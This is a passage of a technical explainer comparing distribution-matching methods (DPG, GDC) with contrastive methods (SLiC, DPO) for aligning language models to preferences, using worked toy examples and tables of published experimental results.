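# Distribution-matching and contrastive methods for aligning language models: gradient variance, baselines and the reward-conditioned posterior

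## The target distribution and the two ways of reaching it

A language model assigns a probability to every possible response to a prompt. Developers usually train one in stages. In pretraining, the model learns language and facts from a very large body of text. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on good example answers then trains it to respond to requests. Finally, preference tuning uses people's judgements of responses to shift the model's probabilities towards the ones they consider better.

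Two families of methods shift the model's distribution over responses. Distribution matching defines a target distribution and fits the model to it. Contrastive learning takes a better and a worse response to the same prompt and raises the probability of the better one relative to the worse one. Both derive from a single objective whose optimal solution has a known formula, though they look quite different in code.

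### From preferences to a reward

The SFT model gives response y after prompt x with probability p0(y|x). The policy, which is the model in training, gives it with probability π(y|x) and begins as a copy of the SFT model. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) describes the standard way of collecting judgements, which is to draw two responses from the SFT model, show both to a human labeller, and record which one the labeller prefers. Each record is called a preference pair. These comparisons are often easier to collect than expert demonstrations.

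A pair ranks two responses without giving either of them a number. The Bradley-Terry model, an old statistical model of comparisons, fills the gap by supposing that each response has a hidden reward r(x,y) and that labellers choose between two responses with probability

P(y1 preferred to y2) = exp(r1) / (exp(r1) + exp(r2)) = σ(r1 − r2),

where σ(u) = 1/(1 + exp(−u)) is the logistic function. Developers then train a reward model, commonly the SFT network with one extra layer that outputs a single number, to make the recorded choices as probable as possible under this formula. Only differences in reward enter it. Add the same amount to the reward of every response to a prompt and all the preference probabilities stay put, so a reward of 3 means nothing by itself.

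The example used from here on has one prompt with four possible responses, A, B, C and D. The SFT model gives them probabilities 0.50, 0.30, 0.15 and 0.05, and their values of exp(r) are 1, 2, 4 and 8. The best response, D, is therefore also the rarest. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, a labeller would choose D over A eight times in nine, and C over B two times in three.

### The objective and its optimum

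Maximising expected reward alone would put all the probability on D. Rafailov and colleagues give two reasons for not wanting this. The policy would lose its diversity, and it would drift away from the kind of response on which the reward model is accurate. The usual objective therefore charges the policy for moving away from the SFT model:

J(π) = E_π[r(x,y)] − β KL(π||p0).

E_π means the average over responses drawn from π. The Kullback-Leibler divergence, KL(a||b) = Σ a(y) log(a(y)/b(y)), is zero when two distributions agree and positive otherwise. The temperature β sets the weight of the penalty for moving away from the original model.

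The best policy under this objective takes only a few lines to find. Both terms are averages over π, so they go under one average:

J(π) = E_π[r − β log(π/p0)] = −β E_π[log(π / (p0 exp(r/β)))].

Call the expression under π in that last fraction P(y|x) = p0(y|x) exp(r(x,y)/β). It is positive for every response but does not sum to one. Dividing it by its sum Z(x), the partition function, gives a proper distribution:

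p*(y|x) = p0(y|x) exp(r(x,y)/β) / Z(x).

Now replace P by Z times p*. Since Z does not depend on which response came up, its logarithm leaves the average, and what remains is

J(π) = β log Z(x) − β KL(π||p*).

Only the divergence depends on the policy, so maximising J is equivalent to minimising KL(π||p*). The optimal policy is p*, which gives J = β log Z.

This short proof comes from *On Reinforcement Learning and Distribution Matching for Fine-Tuning Language Models* (Korbak, Dymetman and colleagues, 2022). It shows that reinforcement learning with a KL penalty is distribution matching, with a target that the reward and β define implicitly. Researchers had generally treated it as reward maximisation, with the penalty as a restraint. The result holds even if the policy isn't flexible enough to reach p*. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (Dymetman, 2026) explains that within any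 restricted set of policies, the one with the highest J is the one with the smallest KL(π||p*).

In the example, with β = 1, the numbers come out as follows.

| Response | p0 | exp(r) | P | p* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.238 |
| B | 0.30 | 2 | 0.60 | 0.286 |
| C | 0.15 | 4 | 0.60 | 0.286 |
| D | 0.05 | 8 | 0.40 | 0.190 |
| Sum | 1.00 | | Z = 2.10 | 1.000 |

The target cuts A's probability to less than half its SFT value and nearly quadruples D's, but D remains the least likely response. The SFT model has J = 0.520, and the target has J = log 2.1 = 0.742. A policy that always answered D would earn the highest available reward, 2.079, but incur a penalty of log 20 = 2.996 for raising D's probability from 5% to 100%. Its J would be −0.916, lower than the SFT model's.

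A lower β makes the target much sharper. At β = 0.5, D's share rises to 0.438 and A's falls to 0.068. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2026) point out in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* that linear differences in reward become exponential differences in probability, so at β = 0.001 the target is effectively a single answer. At any β, two responses with equal rewards keep the probability ratio they had under the SFT model.

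With four responses, Z is a sum of four terms. For a real model, the sum runs over every possible text, and a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens (the word pieces that a model reads and writes) allows about 10^470 texts of a hundred tokens. P is easy to compute for a given response, because it takes one pass through the SFT model and one through the reward model. But computing p* exactly, or sampling from it directly, is infeasible. The two families differ largely in how they work around this.

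### Forward and reverse KL

KL divergence is not symmetric. The reverse KL, KL(π||p*), averages over the policy's responses and penalises the policy for putting probability where the target has little. The forward KL, KL(p*||π), averages over the target's responses and penalises the policy for missing parts of the target. In the example, a policy that always answered C would have a reverse KL of 1.25 but an infinite forward KL, because it would give no probability to three responses that the target includes.

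The difference shows up in the very first training step. Suppose the toy policy has four parameters, one logit per response, which a softmax turns into probabilities by exponentiating each and dividing by the total. Amos (2026), in *On numerical issues of divergences between nearly equal distributions*, gives the gradients for this case. For the forward KL the gradient is π − p*. For the reverse KL it is π(s − E_π[s]), where s = log(π/p*). Training moves against the gradient, so a policy that starts at p0 receives these pushes on its logits:

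| Response | Step under forward KL | Step under reverse KL |
|---|---|---|
| A | −0.262 | −0.260 |
| B | −0.014 | +0.052 |
| C | +0.136 | +0.130 |
| D | +0.140 | +0.078 |

Under the forward KL, the push on each response equals the gap between its target probability and its probability under the policy, and D gets the largest upward push. Under the reverse KL, the push includes the policy's probability of the response as a factor, so D, at 5%, gets little more than half the push it gets under the forward KL. The reverse KL is therefore slow to raise the probability of good responses that the policy seldom produces.

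Both divergences have their minimum at π = p* if the policy can represent the target. When it cannot, Amos notes, forward KL typically gives a policy that covers all the target's peaks, while reverse KL often gives one that concentrates on a few. Researchers disagree about how much this matters in practice. Kruszewski, Erbacher and colleagues (2025), in *Whatever Remains Must Be True*, attribute the loss of diversity in models tuned for reasoning with reinforcement learning to reverse KL. GX-Chen and colleagues respond that the target itself is often concentrated on very few responses, in which case a policy that matched it perfectly would also lack diversity. The two explanations apply to different settings of β. In the example, the target is spread out at β = 1 and so cannot explain a loss of diversity, but at β = 0.001 it would be hard to attribute the loss to anything else.

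The choice between forward and reverse KL is clearer when the target gives some texts zero probability. For example, if a checker marks answers right or wrong, the target might give wrong answers no probability. Ordinary language models give every text some probability, however tiny, so, as Dymetman observes, their reverse KL to such a target is infinite. The forward KL stays finite, and the model can be trained directly toward the target.

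### Gradients from samples

No one can sum over 10^470 texts to compute a gradient either, so training has to estimate it from a batch of sampled responses. The tool for this is the score, ∇log π(y|x), which is the direction in parameter space that raises the log-probability of response y fastest. Because ∇π = π ∇log π, the gradient of any average under the policy is itself an average under the policy:

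∇E_π[f(y)] = Σ f(y) ∇π(y|x) = E_π[f(y) ∇log π(y|x)].

Here f can be any quantity that does not depend on the parameters, such as a reward. Averaging the product of f and the score over sampled responses gives an unbiased estimate of the gradient of f's expected value.

Set f = 1 and the left-hand side is the gradient of a constant, since probabilities always sum to one. Hence

E_π[∇log π(y|x)] = 0.

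The expected score is zero. In the toy policy, the score on the logit of D is 0.95 when the sample is D, which happens one time in twenty at p0, and −0.05 otherwise, so the two cancel in expectation. Subtracting any constant from f therefore does not change the expected gradient. The constant is called a baseline, and *Monte Carlo Gradient Estimation in Machine Learning* (2019) recommends always using one because it can make the estimate less noisy without adding bias. Korbak and colleagues apply the same identity to the KL penalty. The penalty depends on the policy's own parameters, which adds a term to the gradient of J, but that term is −β times the expected score and so equals zero. The gradient is then an average of (r − β log(π/p0)) times the score.

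The forward KL needs one more device. Its gradient is −E_p*[∇log π], an average over responses from the target, and nobody can draw those. Importance sampling draws from some convenient proposal q(y|x) and corrects with a ratio:

E_p*[f(y)] = E_q[(p*(y|x)/q(y|x)) f(y)].

If the proposal is the SFT model, the importance weights p*/q in the example are 0.476, 0.952, 1.905 and 3.810. A appears in half of all draws, while D appears in one of twenty but has eight times A's weight. Owen (2018) writes in *Monte Carlo* that importance sampling can make an intractable problem easy when done well, but can also give infinite variance.

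These weights contain Z, which is unknown. The usual solution is to compute P/q for each sample and divide it by the total over the batch, which cancels any constant factor, including Z. A batch of A, A, B and C has P/q of 1, 1, 2 and 4, so the self-normalised weights are 0.125, 0.125, 0.25 and 0.5. Self-normalising introduces a bias, which shrinks as the batch grows.

### Two families, one form of update

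In distribution matching, the developer fixes a target distribution, draws responses from a proposal distribution, and weights each response by the ratio of its probability under the target to its probability under the proposal. The developer then trains the model to raise each response's log-probability in proportion to its weight. Distributional policy gradients (DPG) and Generation with Distributional Control (GDC) are the main early methods. The target need not come from a reward model. Korbak and colleagues give the example of requiring that half of all generated texts mention a woman. No reward for a single text can express this requirement, because it applies to the whole distribution.

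Contrastive methods, chiefly Sequence Likelihood Calibration (SLiC) and Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), train on preference pairs, and each update raises the log-probability of the preferred response and lowers that of the rejected one. The pairs can come from a fixed dataset, so the policy doesn't need to generate responses during training. DPO has the same target distribution p* as the objective above, but it doesn't require estimating the partition function, which cancels in the difference between the rewards of two responses to the same prompt.

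Despite the difference in outlook, the update has one shape throughout, a sum over samples of a weight times the score:

update = Σ_i w_i ∇log π(y_i|x).

*DeepSeekMath* (2024), a report on a language model for mathematics, used this form to compare supervised, contrastive and reinforcement-learning methods. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (Wang, Ramnath and colleagues, 2024) extends it to pretraining, and *LaViDa-R1* (2026) uses it to combine several kinds of training in one model. In this form, methods differ in where the samples come from and how they set the weights.

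| Method | Source of the samples | Weight w |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | chosen example answers | 1 |
| Rejection-sampling fine-tuning | SFT model | 1 if correct, 0 if not |
| Policy gradient on J | the policy | r − β log(π/p0) |
| Distribution matching | a proposal q | p*/q, usually self-normalised |
| Contrastive learning | preference pairs | positive for the preferred response, equal and negative for the rejected one |

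The source of the samples and their weights both matter in practice. *DeepSeekMath* tested a 1.3-billion-parameter model on two mathematics benchmarks. Rejection-sampling fine-tuning did clearly better with samples from the current policy than with samples from the frozen SFT model, weighted the same way. GRPO, a reinforcement-learning method that also gives negative weights to poor answers, did better still.

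Despite the shared form, distribution matching does not maximise a reward. When the policy is its own proposal, the weights are proportional to P/π. Korbak and colleagues explain that P/π is not a reward to be maximised, because it changes with the policy's parameters and the additional gradient term does not vanish as it did for the KL penalty. The average of P/π under the policy is Z, 2.1 in the example, for every policy that gives all four responses some probability, so training cannot increase it. Both kinds of method do, however, estimate a weighted average of scores from a limited batch, so both estimates are noisy.

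That noise is the usual explanation for why contrastive methods have been more widely adopted than distribution-matching ones. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert lists Zephyr, Llama 3 Instruct, Tülu 3 and Nemotron 4 340B among the models whose developers used DPO or a variant, and by 2025 the method had its own survey, *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025). DPG and GDC have no comparable record in preference tuning. In *BRAIN*, Pandey, Nandwani and colleagues (2024) attribute this gap primarily to the high variance of the gradient estimate, and they built the distribution-matching method BRAIn to close it.

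The history of adoption gives some reason to doubt that noisy gradients explain why developers used distribution matching so little for preference tuning. DPO is easy to implement, takes little compute, and needs neither a separate reward model nor fresh samples. Those advantages might have won developers over even if the gradients of competing methods had been less noisy. A method can also go unused for reasons other than noisy importance weights. SLiC is contrastive too and came out before DPO, yet Lambert reports that it did not catch on, for a mixture of reasons that are hard to separate.

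## Distributional policy gradients and Generation with Distributional Control

Distributional policy gradients (DPG) were developed because researchers could write down the distribution they wanted but had no general way to sample text from it. In *Distributional Reinforcement Learning for Energy-Based Sequential Models*, Parshakova, Andreoli and Dymetman (2019) defined an unnormalised target P by multiplying the probability that an ordinary language model gives a text by a factor that depends on features of the whole text. In earlier work, they had used rejection sampling to turn such a target into a usable model. They drew texts from an easier proposal distribution, discarded some so that the rest followed the target, and trained on those that remained. Rejection sampling needs a known upper bound on the ratio of P to the proposal's probability, which is unavailable for many targets, whereas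 DPG needs no samples from the target.

### The DPG update

The loss is the forward KL, whose gradient requires an average of scores over the target. DPG estimates that average by importance sampling, at first with the policy itself as the proposal. The texts in these experiments answered no prompt, so y stands alone in the formulas. With p* written as P/Z, the update is

−∇KL(p*||π) = (1/Z) E_π[(P(y)/π(y)) ∇log π(y)].

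Z is the same for all texts and only rescales the step, so DPG folds it into the learning rate. Each on-policy step samples a text from the policy, computes P/π, and moves the parameters along the score in proportion to that ratio.

In early trials this version had difficulty converging. Parshakova and colleagues suspected that part of the trouble lay in the sampling distribution, which is the policy itself and so changes with every update. Reinforcement learning has a similar problem, and algorithms such as proximal policy optimisation (PPO) control it by limiting how far the policy moves at a time. The off-policy version of DPG draws from a proposal q that stays fixed for a while:

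−∇KL(p*||π) = (1/Z) E_q[(P(y)/q(y)) ∇log π(y)].

A given text now keeps the same weight until the proposal q changes. Parshakova and colleagues replaced q with the current policy only when the policy predicted a held-out set of texts better than q did. This worked much better, and they used it for all their main experiments. Their explanation of the on-policy failure is plausible, but they described it as a probable and partial cause and did not isolate it from other causes.

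The experiments used strings of 30 random zeros and ones that all contained a fixed pattern. With 500 training strings, the DPG model produced the pattern about 280 times as often as the original model, compared with 225 times for a model trained on true samples from the target. These two models predicted test strings almost equally well. With 20,000 training strings, the gain disappeared because the original model had already learned the pattern without DPG. DPG could therefore reach its target, though on a problem far simpler than natural language.

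In the running example, a proposal equal to the SFT model gives A, B, C and D the weights 1, 2, 4 and 8. A single sample pushes the four logits as follows:

| Sampled response | Chance | Weight | Push on A | Push on B | Push on C | Push on D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | 1 | +0.50 | −0.30 | −0.15 | −0.05 |
| B | 0.30 | 2 | −1.00 | +1.40 | −0.30 | −0.10 |
| C | 0.15 | 4 | −2.00 | −1.20 | +3.40 | −0.20 |
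| D | 0.05 | 8 | −4.00 | −2.40 | −1.20 | +7.60 |
| Average | | | −0.550 | −0.030 | +0.285 | +0.295 |

The average update is in the right direction, since it equals the exact forward-KL step multiplied by Z, which is 2.1. But all the weights are positive, so each update pushes up the probability of every sampled response, and A's probability falls only when other responses are sampled and take probability from it. With four samples per batch, one batch in sixteen contains only A and raises its probability, even though matching the target requires lowering it from 0.50 to 0.238. GDC++, a later version of the method, subtracts Z as a baseline, which gives A a negative weight.

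### Why DPG is not reward maximisation

The on-policy update looks just like REINFORCE, the simplest policy-gradient algorithm, with P/π where the reward would be. The extra gradient term that separates it from reward maximisation comes from the product rule. For a reward R that itself depends on the policy,

∇E_π[R] = E_π[R ∇log π] + E_π[∇R].

The second term is zero for an ordinary reward. For R = P/π, the gradient of R is −(P/π) ∇log π, and the two terms cancel. In the example, the first term pushes the logit of D up by 0.295 and the second pushes it down by 0.295. This is why the average stays constant at 2.1. DPG follows only the first term, which points in the direction that reduces the forward KL.

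A policy gradient with a fixed reward and no penalty keeps shifting probability towards the highest-scoring response. In DPG, the weight P/π of a response falls as the policy makes that response more likely. Once the policy matches the target, all four weights equal 2.1 and the expected update is zero.

A developer could instead use P as the reward, but Parshakova and colleagues warn that this would concentrate the policy on a few texts. In the example, P is 0.50 for A, 0.60 for B and C, and 0.40 for D. An optimal policy would therefore produce only B and C, in any proportion, and never D, which has the highest original reward.

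### Constraints on a whole distribution

Khalifa, Elsahar and Dymetman (2020) applied DPG to GPT-2 in *A Distributional Approach to Controlled Text Generation*, which introduced a framework called Generation with Distributional Control (GDC). A developer chooses features, each a function φ(y) of a text y, and specifies the average each feature should have across the model's outputs. A pointwise constraint requires a yes-or-no feature, such as being about sport, to average 1, which means every text must have it. A distributional constraint sets some other average, such as half of all texts mentioning a woman.

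Many distributions can satisfy the same constraints. GDC picks the one with the smallest KL(p*||p0), where p0 is the original model, so that the tuned model keeps as much as possible of the original's fluency and variety. A known theorem gives the form of the solution:

P(y) = p0(y) exp(λ1 φ1(y) + … + λk φk(y)),

with one coefficient λ per constraint. Distributions of this form are called an exponential family. For a pointwise constraint the coefficient would have to be infinite, and the target is simply the original model restricted to texts that satisfy the constraint.

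To fit the coefficients, Khalifa and colleagues drew 20,000 texts from the original model and gave each one the importance weight exp(λφ). The self-normalised weighted average of φ estimates how common the feature would be under the target, and gradient descent adjusts λ until the estimate comes close to the required value. One of their models wrote about women in 7.4% of its biographies, and they wanted 50%. In 20,000 texts that is about 1,480 biographies of women, whose weighted share is

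1,480 e^λ / (1,480 e^λ + 18,520).

The share reaches one half when e^λ is 12.5, or λ is about 2.5. The resulting target makes each biography of a woman 12.5 times as likely relative to the other biographies, and leaves the proportions within each group unchanged.

Rewards on single texts cannot express this target directly. Maximising a reward of 1 for each text about a woman, with no penalty, leads to 100% of texts being about women. With a KL penalty, the share depends on β. The GDC target has the same form as p0 exp(r/β), so with this reward and β = 0.40, exactly half the texts would be about women at the optimum. The reward alone does not determine this value of β, so it has to be worked out from the desired share, as GDC's fitting step does. Korbak and colleagues similarly object that β has no clear meaning in KL-penalised reinforcement learning.

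### When to replace the proposal

Importance sampling works well when the proposal is close to the target, and the original GPT-2 often isn't. In GDC there is no held-out set of target texts on which to compare the policy with the proposal. Khalifa and colleagues therefore estimate each one's forward KL from the samples they already have, using

KL(p*||π) = −log Z + (1/Z) E_q[(P/q) log(P/π)],

where a running average of P/q stands in for Z. The policy becomes the new proposal only if its estimated divergence is lower than the current proposal's. This is the KL-adaptive rule. An error in Z cannot reverse the decision, because the difference between the two divergences is (1/Z) E_q[(P/q) log(q/π)], which has the same sign for any positive Z.

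In the running example, the SFT model starts at a forward KL of 0.248 from the target. A policy with probabilities halfway between the SFT model's and the target's would have a lower forward KL, so it would qualify as the new proposal. The weights would then be 1.35, 2.05, 2.75 and 3.33, which are much more even than the 1, 2, 4 and 8 under the SFT model.

Khalifa and colleagues tested the rule on three single-word constraints, "US", "Paris" and "Vampire", ordered from most to least frequent. Training with a frozen proposal converged much more slowly, especially for the rarest word. Using the rule with total variation distance, another measure of how far apart two distributions are, gave about the same speed as using it with KL.

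### The GPT-2 experiments

These older results come from the smallest GPT-2, with 117 million parameters, generating passages of up to 40 tokens. Khalifa and colleagues tested 17 pointwise constraints: nine required a particular word, four required a word from a list, and four required a classifier to assign a label such as "very positive". They compared GDC with REINFORCE, rewarded for satisfying the constraint, and with the KL-penalised reinforcement learning that Ziegler and colleagues introduced in 2019.

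REINFORCE soon satisfied the constraints but drifted far from GPT-2 and became repetitive. Ziegler's method satisfied them slightly more often than GDC, but its output was less varied and its training much less stable. GDC came closest to the target distribution. Under the "very positive" constraint, Ziegler's method produced one sentence, which thanked readers for supporting journalism, 4,418 times in 10,000 samples. A version of REINFORCE that used P as its reward produced the same sentence all 10,000 times.

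Korbak and colleagues ran a similar comparison in 2022, and two sets of their published final figures appear here. Self-BLEU-5 measures how much samples repeat one another's phrases, so a lower score means more varied samples.

| Constraint | Method | Satisfied | KL(p*\|\|π) | KL(π\|\|p0) | Self-BLEU-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word "amazing" | Original GPT-2 | 0% | 6.02 | 0.00 | 0.82 |
| | REINFORCE | 100% | 134.31 | 78.39 | 0.96 |
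| | Ziegler | 82% | 4.56 | 5.88 | 0.88 |
| | GDC | 65% | 2.57 | 5.06 | 0.87 |
| Positive sentiment | Original GPT-2 | 17% | 2.06 | 0.01 | 0.81 |
| | REINFORCE | 100% | 153.75 | 80.07 | 0.95 |
| | Ziegler | 98% | 5.70 | 5.98 | 0.91 |
| | GDC | 59% | 1.68 | 1.89 | 0.87 |

The original model's KL(p*||π) is also the distance a perfect solution must move from GPT-2. That distance is about 6 for always including "amazing" and about 2 for always being positive. REINFORCE moved about thirteen times as far as necessary when trained to include "amazing" and nearly forty times as far as necessary when trained for positive sentiment.

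The comparison with Ziegler's method is less clear-cut. The experimenters set its penalty to target a divergence of 6 from GPT-2 on every task, which is about right for "amazing" but nearly three times what positive sentiment requires. That setting may explain some of the variety Ziegler's method lost. KL(p*||π) is also the quantity that GDC trains on, while Ziegler's method has a different target. Even on this measure, GDC's progress was uneven. The divergence fell by more than half for "amazing" and by less than a fifth for sentiment, but rose slightly, from 2.65 to 2.70, for a list of political words.

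For the distributional constraints, Khalifa and colleagues used a GPT-2 that they had fine-tuned on Wikipedia biographies. They imposed the constraint on women by itself and the four constraints on professions together.

| Share of biographies | Wanted | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 50% | 7.4% | 36.7% |
| Art | 40% | 10.9% | 31.6% |
| Science | 40% | 1.5% | 20.1% |
| Business and politics | 10% | 10.9% | 10.2% |
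| Sports | 10% | 19.5% | 11.9% |

Every share moved in the right direction, but the large increases fell short of their targets. Part of the shortfall for women may come from the fitted target rather than the policy. The fitting step stopped once the squared error fell below 0.01, which for a single constraint allows an error of up to ten percentage points, so the fitted target may have contained only about 40% women.

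### Why the policies stopped short

Noisy importance weights may be one reason why GDC left many texts without the required word. Khalifa and colleagues removed the weights in one experiment by fine-tuning on true samples from the target. They sampled a million texts from GPT-2, which took about 48 hours, kept the 4,600 that contained "amazing", and used most of those for ordinary supervised fine-tuning. When the model predicted held-out texts best, only 56% of its outputs contained the word, and raising that figure further meant overfitting. Noisy weights therefore cannot be the whole explanation, although the training set was small and more data might have raised the percentage.

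Noise did matter, however. In *disco*, which presents their software library for GDC, Kruszewski, Rozen and Dymetman (2023) repeated the "amazing" test with batches of 128 to 4,096 texts while holding the total number of samples constant. With small batches, a respectable share of texts contained "amazing", but the model diverged very far from the target, a sign that it had deteriorated. With the largest batch, 57% of texts contained the word and the forward KL was 1.47.

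An identity that Kim, Thonet and colleagues (2024) prove in *Guaranteed Generation from Large Language Models* makes it possible to split that figure. For a pointwise constraint,

KL(p*||π) = KL(p*||π′) − log s,

where s is the share of the policy's texts that satisfy the constraint and π′ is the policy's distribution over those texts alone. With s at 0.57, the missing word accounts for 0.56 of the 1.47. The other 0.91 comes from texts that do contain "amazing" but in the wrong proportions. A sampling step after training corrected most of both: it accepted texts at random according to P/q, kept about one in ten, and brought the divergence down to 0.08 with every text containing the word.

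The same identity shows that at least one of the 2022 estimates is wrong. For the word "WikiLeaks", Ziegler's method has a reported forward KL of 0.00, but 32% of its texts lacked the word, which alone implies a forward KL of at least 0.39. Small differences between methods on this measure are therefore not very reliable.

Kim and colleagues also prove that if P ≠ NP, then for some models and constraints, no ordinary language model can match the target exactly. P ≠ NP is the standard conjecture that some problems with quickly checkable answers have no quick solution. The proof constructs a very hard case and does not show that "amazing" is one. Their remedy, GUARD, uses DPG to train an approximation, called a proposal, and then samples from it until a text passes the check. Training starts slowly when almost no samples pass, so they first draw samples from a model prompted to satisfy the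 constraint. *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference* (2025) also tests DPG as a way to learn a proposal.

### Targets that depend on the prompt

Preference tuning uses prompts, and Z differs from one prompt to the next, so it can no longer be absorbed into the learning rate. A prompt on which the original model seldom satisfies the constraint has a small Z and, without correction, contributes little to training. Korbak, Elsahar and colleagues (2021), in *Controlling Conditional Language Models without Catastrophic Forgetting*, estimate Z(x) separately for each prompt by averaging P/π over a batch of responses, and divide the weights by this estimate.

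They tested this on T5 by requiring it to translate number words in English sentences as digits in French. The share of translations that complied rose from 0.6% to about 70%, with almost no loss of quality. A version that used one constant Z for all prompts did much worse. REINFORCE learned to append all the digits to the end of every translation, which met the requirement but ruined the text. The successful version sampled from the policy itself instead of a frozen proposal, so DPG can learn even when the sampling distribution changes during training.

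## SLiC, DPO and other contrastive methods

Contrastive methods compare two responses to the same prompt, so they need neither importance weights nor an estimate of Z(x). However, a pair of responses determines only the difference between their log-probabilities, not the value of either.

### Sequence Likelihood Calibration

The original SLiC method ranked a model's outputs by their similarity to a reference answer. Zhao, Joshi and colleagues (2023), in *SLiC-HF*, replaced similarity with human preference. For a preferred response y+ and a rejected response y−, their loss is

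max(0, δ − log π(y+|x) + log π(y−|x)) − λ log π(yref|x).

The max(…) term is a hinge loss that falls to zero once the log-probability of the preferred response exceeds that of the rejected one by the margin δ, which Zhao and colleagues set to 1. The λ term raises the probability of a reference response, which can be a human-written answer or the best of the model's own samples. This keeps the policy near the SFT model, much as a KL penalty would, but without storing a second copy of the model in memory.

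If D is preferred to A in the running example, log π(D) − log π(A) is log(0.05/0.50) = −2.30 at the start of training, so the hinge loss is 3.30. Ignoring the λ term, the update weights the score of D by +1 and the score of A by −1. These weights stay the same until D is e ≈ 2.72 times as likely as A, and then drop to zero.

In the target distribution at β = 1, D is only 0.8 times as likely as A. The hinge loss cannot reproduce that ratio, because it contains neither the SFT model's probabilities nor the strength of the preference. If many labellers compare A with D, the average hinge loss is lowest when D is 2.72 times as likely as A, whether eight in nine labellers choose D or only six in ten.

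SLiC-HF has two variants. The sample-rank variant draws eight responses per prompt from the SFT model and labels them with a model trained on human preferences. If that model compares responses in pairs, a knockout tournament among the eight yields seven training pairs. The direct variant trains directly on the human-labelled pairs, even though other models wrote the responses.

Zhao and colleagues tested both on summaries of Reddit posts, using a T5 model with 770 million parameters. They used an 11-billion-parameter ranking model to compare the summaries with human-written ones.

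| Training | Win rate | Average words |
|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 45.0% | 23.6 |
| Further fine-tuning on the best of eight samples | 65.4% | 28.3 |
| SLiC-HF, direct | 82.9% | 41.0 |
| SLiC-HF, sample-rank | 86.2% | 38.0 |

The sample-rank variant and fine-tuning on the best sample used the same ranking model and number of samples, so the 21-point difference between them suggests that lowering the probability of rejected responses helps a great deal. However, the ranking model had also supplied the training labels, and the SLiC summaries were much longer. Human raters confirmed the direction of the result on 100 posts, picking the sample-rank summary as the best of four 73% of the time. They also preferred it, by 66% to 34%, to summaries from an older 6-billion-parameter model trained with PPO, but this advantage largely disappeared among summaries of similar length.

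The direct variant was less stable. Its summaries kept getting longer as the loss fell, and its 82.9% comes from a checkpoint the experimenters selected with the ranking model.

### Deriving DPO

To derive DPO, Rafailov and colleagues take the logarithm of the target p* = p0 exp(r/β)/Z and solve for the reward:

r(x,y) = β log(p*(y|x)/p0(y|x)) + β log Z(x).

For response D at β = 1, the right-hand side is log(3.81) + log(2.1) = 2.079, which is log 8, the reward that D had to begin with. The Bradley-Terry formula uses only the difference between two rewards. For a preferred response yw and a rejected response yl to the same prompt, the two copies of β log Z(x) cancel, and

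P(yw preferred to yl) = σ(β log(p*(yw|x)/p0(yw|x)) − β log(p*(yl|x)/p0(yl|x))).

This expresses the labellers' choices in terms of the unknown optimal policy. DPO puts the trainable policy in its place and makes the recorded choices as probable as possible. With r̂(x,y) = β log(π(y|x)/p0(y|x)), the loss is

L = −E[log σ(r̂(x,yw) − r̂(x,yl))].

This is the usual loss for training a reward model, except that the reward is computed from the policy's own probabilities. Rafailov and colleagues call r̂ the implicit reward and prove that, under mild assumptions, rewards of this form can represent any preferences that a Bradley-Terry reward can. Adding a constant to all rewards for a prompt changes neither the preferences nor the optimal policy, so subtracting β log Z(x) from any reward function gives an equivalent one with the required form. In the example, this means subtracting 0.742 from all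 four rewards.

The update is

−∇L = β E[σ(r̂(x,yl) − r̂(x,yw)) (∇log π(yw|x) − ∇log π(yl|x))].

The σ factor is the probability of the wrong choice under the current implicit rewards. It is close to 1 when the policy ranks a pair wrongly by a wide margin and close to 0 when it ranks the pair correctly by a wide margin. Rafailov and colleagues found in experiments that removing this factor could make the model's output degenerate.

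At the start of training the policy equals the SFT model, so every implicit reward is zero and the σ factor is one half. At β = 1, a label that favours D therefore gives the score of D a weight of +0.5 and the score of A a weight of −0.5. When D has become 0.8 times as likely as A, these weights have shrunk to +1/9 and −1/9. One label in nine favours A, and at this point it gives D a weight of −8/9 and A a weight of +8/9. The updates from the two kinds of label therefore cancel on average at 0.8, which is the ratio in p*. Repeated labels lead DPO to this ratio, while SLiC continues to 2.72.

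### What bounded weights avoid

The table compares the first update from A and D under three methods. The DPG row sums the updates from one sample of each response, drawn from the SFT model.

| Method | Weight on A | Weight on D | Push on A | Push on B | Push on C | Push on D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SLiC | −1 | +1 | −1 | 0 | 0 | +1 |
| DPO, β = 1 | −0.5 | +0.5 | −0.5 | 0 | 0 | +0.5 |
| DPG | 1 | 8 | −3.50 | −2.70 | −1.35 | +7.55 |

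The hinge loss never gives a weight larger than 1 in magnitude, and DPO never gives one larger than β, so a rare response with a high reward cannot dominate a batch the way D does under DPG. The two weights in a pair also sum to zero. In the toy policy, each score has one term that raises the sampled response's logit and another that lowers all four logits in proportion to their probabilities. The second term is the same for A and D, so it cancels, and the logits of B and C do not change.

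DPO does not need importance weights because it fits a ratio for each pair instead of an average over the whole target. If the policy is flexible enough, the best ratio of D to A is 0.8 whether that pair makes up 1% or 50% of the data. The proposal determines which ratios the data cover and, if the policy cannot fit them all, which ones it fits best.

Learning from rare responses is still difficult. Two independent draws from the SFT model include D less than 10% of the time. More than a third of the time, both draws are the same response, and there is nothing to learn from the pair. Because D is rare, a contrastive method makes few updates that involve it, while DPG makes occasional very large updates.

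### Drawing better pairs

One remedy is to draw the pairs from a distribution in which good responses are more common. Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Statistical Rejection Sampling Improves Preference Optimization*, argue that pairs for estimating the optimal policy should come from that policy. Their method, RSO, approximates this by rejection sampling:

1. Train a ranking model on human preferences, and turn its comparisons with one baseline response into a reward for each response.
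2. Draw 64 candidate responses per prompt from the SFT model.
3. Accept each candidate with probability exp((r − rmax)/β), where rmax is the highest reward among the candidates not yet accepted.
4. Repeat until eight responses have passed, then pair them up and label the pairs with the ranking model.
5. Train the policy on these pairs with a contrastive loss.

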